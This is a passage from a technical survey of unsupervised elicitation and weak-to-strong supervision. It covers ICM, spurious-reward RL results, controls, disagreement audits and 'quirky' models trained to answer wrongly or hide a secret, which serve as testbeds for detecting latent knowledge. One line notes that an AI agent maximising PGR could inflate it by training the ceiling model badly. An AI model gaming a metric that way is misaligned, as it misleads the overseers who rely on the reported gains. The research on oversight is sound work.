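Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) asks for more than consistency within pairs. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a whole dataset, then fine-tune the model on those labels. They score a set of labels D by

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem that are both marked true. P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. It is the sum, over all examples, of the log probability the model gives to an example's label when shown all the other labelled examples. The weight α balances the two parts.

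Their own illustration has four statements about which of two things is more harmless. The table shows three ways to label them.

| Statement | Labelling 1 | Labelling 2 | Labelling 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | True | False |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | False | True |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True | True |
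| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | True | False | False |

None of the three labellings contains a contradiction. But in labelling 3, the labels on statements about honesty fit one meaning of "harmless" and the labels on statements about code fit the opposite, so the labels predict each other badly. Labelling 2 is coherent but reverses the meaning of "harmless". The model has learned what the word means, so it assigns labelling 1 a higher probability. ICM can therefore use the wording of the task to determine which answers are true, which the CCS loss can't do.

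Marking all four statements true would make the labels easy to predict, and I(D) is mainly there to prevent this. Without I(D), ICM almost always gave every example the same label on one dataset, but rarely did so on another.

Thousands of examples have too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches for a good set step by step.

1. Start with a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
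2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable given all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the pair involved and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if U(D) rises by an amount Δ. If it falls, accept the change only with probability e^(Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

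T starts at 10, so at first the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time. That rate falls to about 2% after a thousand steps under Wen and colleagues' formula. Accepting such changes early helps the search escape from a bad start. Final accuracy on one dataset dropped only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates mutual predictability to a simpler objective, the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to each label when predicting it from the earlier ones only. This sum is the joint log-probability of all the labels. The two objectives nearly agree when the model has seen so many examples that a few more hardly change its predictions. ICM therefore comes close to choosing the labels with the highest joint probability under the model, which are the correct ones only if the model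 treats the task as giving correct labels.

### ICM against human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on judging answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), judging solutions to math word problems (GSM8K), comparing pairs of chatbot responses (Alpaca), and identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3 models. The GSM8K model has 8 billion parameters, and the model for the other tasks has 70 billion. The last column uses the correct labels, except on Alpaca, where it uses labels from single human annotators.

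| Dataset | CCS probe | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | Dataset's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author's gender | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels, and on Alpaca it beat training on human labels. Part of its advantage over CCS comes from fine-tuning the model, since CCS fits only a linear probe.

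The blog-post task comes closest to a case where the model knows more than its supervisors. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test set, 20 points below the model trained on ICM labels. The researchers chose this task to study a capability that models have and people lack, not to improve it.

They also replaced the ICM labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and results got substantially worse. In the 2023 tests, random errors had been among the least harmful. The new tests put the labels in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, so there were few examples over which random errors could cancel out. The researchers suggest that ICM's labels also fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's wrong labels reflect mistakes the model was already inclined to make, and training on them would not correct those mistakes.

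At a larger scale, Wen and colleagues had the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They compared this assistant with one whose reward model learned from production-quality human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the two about equally on average. The unsupervised assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team's summary of an earlier version that used Claude 3.5 Haiku, had claimed that the unsupervised assistant outperformed the human-supervised one.

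In the Claude experiments, reward models trained on 5,000 of ICM's labels beat those trained on 512 human labels, by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the human labels also numbered 5,000, ICM was slightly ahead for Haiku but behind for Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, where most of the reward models scored close to chance, the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what the models already knew.

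The ICM paper shows where the method fails, using an invented person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model was asked only which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The preference was not salient because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's idea of a good poem. Few methods without labels could succeed here, since the task contained no information about the preference. A harder case is when the model has the right concept but a different one is more salient.

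### Simpler methods that come close

In 2026, several researchers asked which parts of ICM produced its gains. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues first put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This recovered 53 to 93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of using correct labels. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so the gain must come from the examples showing the model what the task is and how to reply.

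A better method starts with the model's own guesses, uses some of them as examples for a new round of predictions, and removes contradictions after each round. It recovered 83 to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91 to 99% with fine-tuning. It also needs much less computation than ICM, which recalculates its predictions for every labelled example at each step. For a 70-billion-parameter model, ICM took hours to label 256 examples, while the simpler method took about 40 minutes to label 1,000.

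These results weaken the evidence for ICM in particular. If random labels recover most of the gap on these datasets, it is less impressive that ICM nearly matches correct labels on them. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which may have lowered the untrained model's scores. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% on the blog posts with no examples, compared with about 65% in the ICM paper, so only a few points were left to recover.

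The problem with TruthfulQA is more serious, because ICM's consistency rule for this dataset forced all wrong answers to the same question to share a label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. If the model is sure about London, the rule determines the other three labels. Grouping the answers this way requires the correct labels, so information about them leaked into a method that was supposed to work without them.

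Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Knowing when to stop the search would require correct labels to measure the accuracy against.

The simple unsupervised methods also fell behind on larger datasets. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly did not improve and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues think that fine-tuning on the larger set of correct labels taught the model something new, which training on its own labels could not do.

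### When another feature is more salient than truth

All these tests used roughly balanced data, questions with definite answers, and no feature more salient than the correct answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that lack these favorable conditions. On these datasets they tested CCS and similar probes, the method of repeated guessing, and easy-to-hard probes trained on correctly labelled statements that one number is larger than another.

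In the GSM8K tests, the model had to identify which of two solutions was correct. Adding a sentence saying that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and altering the tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model. Cluster-norm, which should remove such a feature, gave no appreciable improvement.

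The effect also appeared without an artificial distraction. LIAR is a collection of political statements whose factual correctness is unrelated to their political leaning. When the prompt was about correctness, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. The easy-to-hard probe failed in the same way, although all its training labels were correct. When the prompt was about whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods identified toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones.

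CCS also got significantly worse at judging math solutions when its training data was unbalanced, with every solution correct. CCS subtracts the average activation to remove the effect of the final word, but when every claim is true, this should also remove most of the information about truth. By the same reasoning, CCS should fail when every solution is wrong, yet it did at least as well as on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

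They also tested whether the methods could tell safe sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead of these sequences reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. It is striking that labels on such simple statements could help detect malware, though this is only one task.

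The remaining test mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the math and unsure about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the math:

relative confidence = ½·Var(math) / Var(both)

The value is near 1 if only the math scores vary, and 0.5 if both kinds of score have the same distribution. Every method was below 0.6. An accompanying post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that repeated guessing ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The labels were perfectly coherent, but a question about political leaning had replaced the original one, which had no answer.

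They tried two remedies, and neither worked reliably. The first was to train a probe on both the CCS loss and correct labels for easy examples, so that the easy examples might rule out the wrong concept. The second was to combine up to 256 different probes in the hope that some would follow the truth. One such combination was the only method that tracked factual correctness more closely than political leaning on LIAR, but it failed on the online comments.

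Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model, such as weak-to-strong training. The mixture of math and politics is also artificial, and some methods merely learned to tell the two sources apart. But the researchers could see each failure only because they had correct labels for the test questions. If someone used such a method to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways people would miss, they would have no such labels and might not find out that the method had failed until after the harm had occurred.

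## Controls and checks on an apparent gain

Even a score measured against correct labels doesn't show what produced it. The student may have been just as good before training, it may have memorised the test, or any kind of training, with any labels, may have raised its score.

### What the model scores without training

Before crediting weak labels with drawing out a capability, we need to know how well the model does without them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares fine-tuning on correct labels with zero-shot prompting, which gives the model only the question, and 5-shot prompting, which adds five correctly solved examples. Across seven language tasks, both kinds of prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest models. On many of the tasks, those models did about as well with 5-shot prompting as with fine-tuning.

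Prompting may do worse on other tasks. The researchers suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, because prompting should work best on tasks that resemble the pretraining text.

PGR leaves out the untrained score, but we can put it in place of the supervisor's, as *Trust Functions* does:

(student score − untrained score) / (strong ceiling − untrained score)

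In the invented cases below, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%.

| Untrained score with the best prompt | PGR | Share of the gap above the untrained score |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 68% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 74% | 0.50 | −0.67 |

The bottom row does happen in practice, as it did with the chess and math students that got worse with training.

The untrained model's score depends heavily on the prompt, so a poor prompt can make training look more useful than it was. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the untrained scores in several reinforcement learning papers against official or standardised scores for the same models and found discrepancies. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which needs no training.

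### How the ceiling moves PGR

The strong ceiling also comes from a training run, which can go badly. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the student 70%. With a ceiling of 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.50. If the ceiling model scores only 72%, because it had too few examples or a poor learning rate, PGR rises to 10/12, or 0.83, even though the student is no better. Anyone trying to maximise PGR, including an AI agent, could therefore raise it by training the ceiling model badly.

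A small change in the ceiling changes PGR by approximately

−PGR / (ceiling − supervisor)

per point. At a ceiling of 80%, one extra point lowers PGR by about 0.025. At 72%, it lowers PGR by about 0.07, because the gap is narrower and PGR is already higher.

Sampling error in the ceiling score can by itself shift PGR noticeably. On a test of 500 questions, a measured ceiling of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so PGR could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.61 even if the other two scores were exact. Reporting the three raw scores along with PGR lets readers see how much the result depends on the ceiling. The ceiling model should also get as much tuning as the student, and the same extra training steps, as it did in the 2023 experiments with generative fine-tuning.

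### Random rewards that raised math scores

Reinforcement learning experiments in 2025 showed that a gain can be misleading when the only comparison is with correct labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program rewards each with 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

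In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO, replacing the correct rewards with progressively less informative ones. The table shows how much each kind of reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from its initial 49.4%.

| Answers that earn a reward of 1 | Gain in points | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
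| Correct answers | 29.1 | 100% |
| Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| Answers that match a wrong label | 24.1 | 83% |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 | 74% |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 | 47% |

The wrong labels were the model's own most common answers to problems it usually got wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these labels were close to the truth, so training on them still reinforced mostly sound reasoning. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, yet they produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

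Other model families responded differently. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama 3 models gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not help other models.

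### Python that never ran

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that the Qwen math models already showed before training and that training could amplify. They found that 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. The model wrote the program and then predicted its output.

Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, the paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

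The shift toward code can't account for the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65% to 95.6% would have increased the overall score by about 10 points, less than half of the 21.4-point gain. Some of the remainder may come from other changes the researchers observed, such as less repetition.

The researchers tested the explanation by changing how often the model used code. Making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, they rewarded only answers without Python. The format reward then stopped helping, but the wrong labels still produced their full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller one on harder problems.

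A careless comparison would omit an untrained baseline such as the Python prompt, which added 15 points, compared with 21.4 from random rewards.

### A bias in the training algorithm

Random rewards probably didn't work just because most of the rewarded answers happened to be correct. Most of the unrewarded answers were correct too, and GRPO lowers the probability of those. Averaged over many answers, the increases and decreases should cancel out.

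The explanation that Shao and colleagues propose depends on a safeguard in GRPO called clipping, which limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Let A be the answer's advantage, which is positive if its reward was above the average for the same problem and negative if it was below. For each token, training maximises

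min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip keeps r within the two limits. A positive advantage stops raising the token's probability once r exceeds 1 + ε, and a negative one stops lowering it once r falls below 1 − ε.

With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a probability cancel on average while r stays within the clipping limits. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones. Clipping therefore tends to return the probability to where it started.

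*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is lopsided for tokens to which the model already assigns a very high probability. The limits below are for ε = 0.2.

| Starting probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

The token in the bottom row never reaches its upper limit of 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1. Its probability can still fall below the lower limit of 0.68, where only updates that raise it take effect. The same is true of any token with a starting probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce what the model was already likely to write, whether or not it is correct.

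When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, or made only one update per batch so that clipping never applied, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Results without clipping varied a lot between runs, and some runs improved by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, but in the revised abstract of February 2026 they present clipping bias as the explanation and say that the gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

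### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues argued instead that Qwen2.5 had seen many of the test problems and their solutions during pretraining, and that training with random rewards helped it retrieve the answers.

They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and checked whether it could reproduce the remainder word for word.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
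|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Llama's low scores show that the endings are hard to guess, and Qwen's scores drop to zero on the newer problems. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text. This is higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured on complete problems with a different prompt.

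The choice of prompt can affect how large a gain appears. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official system prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template considerably lowers the base models' scores, and they conclude that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the template, because training mostly restored the accuracy the model already had without one.

To test rewards on problems that the model could not have memorised, they generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Exact answers often had many decimals, so they used a partial reward that rose as the model's answer a got closer to the true answer b:

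1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards and wrong labels gave small, unstable improvements on 5-step problems, and these faded on 10-step problems. Rewarding worse answers more than better ones made performance collapse.

This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how much of the gain contamination caused. The arithmetic problems are new, but they are also a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, so a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long decimals. Wu and colleagues also point out that the model's answers before and after random-reward training overlapped much more on MATH-500 than on arithmetic (0.60 against 0.25 on a measure of shared text). But the gap was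 almost as large with correct rewards (0.56 against 0.23), so the kind of problem may explain most of it.

The two AIME competitions make a closer comparison because they have the same format and similar difficulty. On the 2024 problems, random rewards and wrong labels each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This favours the contamination account, though each competition has only 30 problems, so a 4.5-point change amounts to between one and two problems.

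Shao and colleagues, however, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by repeating memorised answers. But when they rewrote a problem with a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have memorised types of problem and ways of solving them, as well as particular answers.

### Gains outside the Qwen family

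Later papers have complicated both accounts. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) asks why the model's initial accuracy was so limited if it already had the answers, and looks inside Qwen for a mechanism that activates memorisation shortcuts during training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

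The effect also appears outside Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a model based on OLMo 2 that was trained with random rewards on prompts of random tokens. When the prompts also told the model to solve a math problem, its accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different with random tokens alone. Since training supplied no actual problems and no informative rewards, the instruction was apparently enough to prompt some useful behavior that training then reinforced.

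*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, considers three explanations for the apparent gain: amplified code reasoning, contamination, and the general strength of the model. The argument for model strength is that clipping bias is too small to carry a training signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The review calls the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It also warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

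### Training on meaningless labels

Whichever explanation is right, the episode suggests repeating the training with labels that carry no information as a control for any claim about weak supervision. *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as a diagnostic baseline and testing on several model families.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the majority-answer reward produced a gain only 5.7 points larger than random rewards did. Without the random-reward control, someone could have reported that the majority-answer reward recovered 93% of the gain from correct rewards without using any correct labels.

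The simplest control for weak-to-strong training is to shuffle the weak labels among the training examples. This keeps the proportion of yes and no answers but removes any connection with the questions. If the strong model scores 62% before training, 72% after training on the real weak labels and 68% after training on the shuffled ones, the content of the labels accounts for only 4 of the 10 points gained. The other 6 came from something else in the training, such as learning the answer format.

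Fine-tuning on many shuffled labels trains the student to treat every answer as unpredictable. This can push its score below the untrained student's and make the real labels look better by comparison. A useful alternative might be to fine-tune the student on correct labels for an unrelated task with the same format. A few random labels in a prompt do less damage, so they can serve as a control, and Shrivastava and colleagues used them this way.

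A gain from training on meaningless labels can still be real elicitation, since a model that starts using a better method it had already learned has become more useful. The control shows only that the labels' content did not cause the gain. Telling a recovered skill from a memorised answer requires new test problems, preferably of the same kind as the old ones.

Testing a second model family helps because its pretraining data and behavior differ. Several of the math results in earlier sections, including those of Yuan and colleagues, come from Qwen2.5 students on MATH. Wu and colleagues found that the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B could also complete 21.2% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text. The earlier results may still be correct, but they would be more convincing if they were repeated on newer problems and with students from other families.

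### Checking only the disagreements

The controls described so far require correct labels for a whole test set. If people can work out the correct answers to only a few questions, they can learn more by choosing questions on which the student and supervisor disagree.

On a yes-or-no task, the student's gain is the share of questions on which it corrects the supervisor minus the share on which it makes a new mistake, so only disagreements matter. Let d be the share of questions on which they disagree, and q the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. Then

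gain = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

We can measure d without any correct labels, and only q requires an auditor.

In the earlier example, the student that departed mostly from wrong labels corrected its supervisor on 13.5% of questions and made new mistakes on 5.6%. So d is 0.135 + 0.056, or 0.191, q is 0.135/0.191, or 0.707, and the gain is 0.191 × (2 × 0.707 − 1), or 0.079.

Suppose an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen disagreements and finds that the student was right in about 71. The standard error of q is √(0.707 × 0.293/100), or about 0.046, so the 95% interval for q runs from about 0.62 to 0.80. The interval for the gain is then roughly 0.045 to 0.113. If the auditor instead checked 100 questions drawn from the whole test set, the expected interval would be about −0.005 to 0.163, which would not rule out a loss. The auditor would need around 600 such questions to match the precision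 of checking 100 disagreements.

The audit measures only the student's gain over the supervisor. It doesn't give the student's accuracy, because both models may be wrong when they agree, and it can't give the performance gap recovered (PGR) without a ceiling. On tasks with more than two possible answers, both models may also be wrong when they disagree, so the auditor has to count how often each is right in those cases. The gain is then the disagreement rate, d, times the difference between the shares of disagreements in which the student and the supervisor are right.

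### An auditor with the supervisor's blind spots

The calculation assumes that the auditor is always right. Let a be the auditor's accuracy on disagreements where the student is right, and b the accuracy where the supervisor is right. The auditor will then appear to find that the student wins a share

q′ = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

The table applies this to the same student, whose true gain is 0.079.

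| Auditor | a | b | Apparent q | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.079 |
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.063 |
| Shares the supervisor's errors | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.30 | −0.077 |
| Shares the student's errors | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.133 |

Auditing mistakes that are unrelated to the supervisor's shrink the apparent gain, and we can correct for them if we know how often they occur. Shared mistakes are much worse. An auditor who made the same mistakes as the supervisor would conclude that the student had lost almost eight points when it had gained almost eight. Checking more disagreements would make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

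Auditors who also supplied the labels are likely to repeat their own errors. A code reviewer who missed a hidden flaw will probably miss it again and mark the student wrong for calling the program unsafe. An auditor's general accuracy is also a poor guide, because the questions on which the student and supervisor disagree tend to be harder. The audit needs evidence that the supervisor lacked, such as the result of running the program in a sealed test environment.

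Using another AI model as the auditor creates the opposite risk. If the auditor resembles the student, it will tend to accept the student's mistakes and overstate the gain. Hiding which model wrote each answer prevents the auditor from favouring answers based on their source, but it can still accept mistakes that it would also make.

### Predicting the gain without correct labels

A predictor of gains that needed no correct labels would remove the need to find a reliable auditor. The misfit between student and supervisor is one candidate, but it measures a gain only if the student's representation can express the truth. Goel and colleagues' similarity measure also predicts gains, but calculating it requires the models' accuracies, and therefore some correct labels.

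In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) derive a predictor from the two models' internal representations. They ask what the strong model can learn about the inputs that the weak model can't. As in Li and Cai's analysis, the strong model copies only the part of the weak model's errors that its own representation can express. Here the weak model's representation matters too, because the weak model's errors come from what its representation lacks.

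To calculate this, take n unlabelled inputs and form a table K for each model, whose entries measure how similar its representations of each pair of inputs are. Then compute

P = (K/n)·(K/n + βI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of regularisation. P shrinks each pattern of outputs over the inputs according to how prominent it is in the model's representation. A pattern with strength λ keeps a share λ/(λ + β). If β is 0.1, a pattern of strength 1 keeps 91% and one of strength 0.01 keeps 9%.

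Write P_w for the supervisor, P_s for the student and y for the list of correct answers. Then (I − P_w)y is approximately what the supervisor gets wrong, and P_s(I − P_w)y is the part of it that the student copies. Xue and colleagues prove that

average squared difference between student and ceiling ≈ |P_s(I − P_w)y|² / n

This expression still contains the correct answers. To remove them, the paper uses ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) could multiply the size of any list of answers. If this value is small, the student would copy few of the supervisor's errors, whatever the correct answers are.

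They illustrate the theory with a case in which the student's main feature is the correct answer y, and the supervisor's is a mixture of y and noise:

√η·y + √(1 − η)·noise

The supervisor's squared error is 1 − η and the student's is (1 − η)². With η at 0.6, these are 0.40 and 0.16. The student's many faint features let it fit the weak labels almost perfectly on the training inputs. It still does better than its supervisor on new inputs because those features don't carry the noise over. Xue and colleagues call this benign overfitting. Close agreement on the training examples therefore does not prove that a student will copy its supervisor elsewhere.

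### What the representation measure predicts

Xue and colleagues tested the measure by keeping one strong model fixed and changing its supervisor.

| Strong model | Supervisors | Tasks | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three properties of molecules | Final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other text-embedding models | Two sets of moral judgments | Final layer |
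| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | SciQ, Amazon reviews, CosmosQA | Whole model |

In each setup, students with a lower value of the measure tended to make fewer errors. This held even when the researchers fine-tuned all of Qwen-7B, a case the theory does not cover. The measure also tracked error better than model size did. Among the smaller supervisors for Qwen-7B, the student's error was closely related to the measure but only weakly related to the supervisor's size.

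However, the measure predicts the student's error, not the student's gain over the supervisor. A better supervisor usually produces a better student, so the measure could predict error well just by identifying good supervisors. The supervisors in these experiments were trained on correct labels, so a developer in the same position could estimate their accuracy by testing them on labels held back from training. Comparing the measure with that estimate would be a harder test than comparing it with model size.

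The theory assumes fixed representations, a linear final layer and squared error. It also assumes that each representation has a main part that a sample of inputs captures well, and that the remainder has little effect on new inputs. In practice, the researchers approximate the main part by keeping the components that vary most. They have to choose a cutoff and a value for β. Anyone using the measure without correct labels would need to set both in advance, since tuning them to match the students' errors requires knowing those errors.

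The measure doesn't depend on labels, which is also its main limitation. In the code review example, the same programs could be labelled for safety or for how well the programmer commented the code. The measure would have the same value in both cases, because the two models and the inputs would be the same. It therefore can't show whether the student learned to recognise safe programs or well-commented ones.

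## Experiments in which the hidden knowledge is known

When an ordinary model gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the right answer or has it but gives another. Some researchers therefore train a model to answer correctly in one situation and wrongly in another, so they know that it can find the right answer and which wrong answer it will give instead. They can then apply a method for drawing out latent knowledge and check which of the two answers it recovers.

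### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 quirky models, one for each combination of eight open models and 12 datasets. Most prompts name a character, and the model learns to answer correctly when the name is Alice and to follow a rule that is often wrong when it is Bob.

| Question | When Bob says yes |
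|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit is one too high |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | The city is in the eastern hemisphere |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's largest city |
| Is this answer to the science question right? | The answer appears in the accompanying text |

The researchers trained linear probes on the models' activations using only prompts with Alice, then tested them on prompts with Bob. When the name is Alice, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either. When the name is Bob, the two answers differ, so the test can show which one the probe learned. This is an experimental version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

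The probes' outputs mostly matched the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between untruthful and truthful contexts, a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR). The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in prompts with Alice.

A harder test changes both the name and the difficulty. The probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The difficulty of a sum depends on the size of the smaller number, and the difficulty of a question about a city depends on how few people live there.

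| Probe | PGR on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 0.72 |
| Difference in means | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.60 |
| CCS | 0.54 |
| CRC, a relative of CCS | 0.54 |
| CRC, trained on all questions | 0.36 |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 0.15 |

The top score corresponds to an AUC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The difference-in-means probe uses the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones.

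CCS and CRC need almost no labels, so they could in principle train on the hard questions as well, but doing so made them much worse. Their advantage is that they rarely switched to matching the model's own output when the name changed. The probes trained on labels sometimes did, particularly in the later layers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer, judged on the kind of question it had trained on. Choosing the layer this way requires no labels for Bob's questions.

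The model's activations still contained the correct answer on Bob's prompts. A probe trained on those prompts with correct labels had an AUC of 0.862 in the last layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The shortfall in the table therefore comes mainly from failing to find the right direction in the activations.

Results varied with the dataset and the wording of the prompts. On a dataset about book authors, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64, so the PGRs, which ranged from about −24 to 5, are meaningless. With Mistral 7B, using a variety of phrasings instead of one lowered the average PGR from 0.63 to 0.41, and the PGR for CCS fell from 0.67 to about zero. Ending every prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct brought the average back to 0.61.

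Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when the model's answer was untrustworthy, without working out the correct one. They recorded the outputs of the probes in all layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far the outputs for a new question departed from these. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUC of up to 0.95. The detector did worse on the three datasets where the model's answers for Bob and Alice differed least. If it had only been reacting to an unfamiliar name, it should have worked equally well on every dataset.

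In a later testbed, the model keeps a secret instead of making mistakes. For *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it. Neither the training data nor the prompt contained the word. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the external probe with a second persona, trained in the same model and with access to its internal states.

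### Sensors that no longer show the truth

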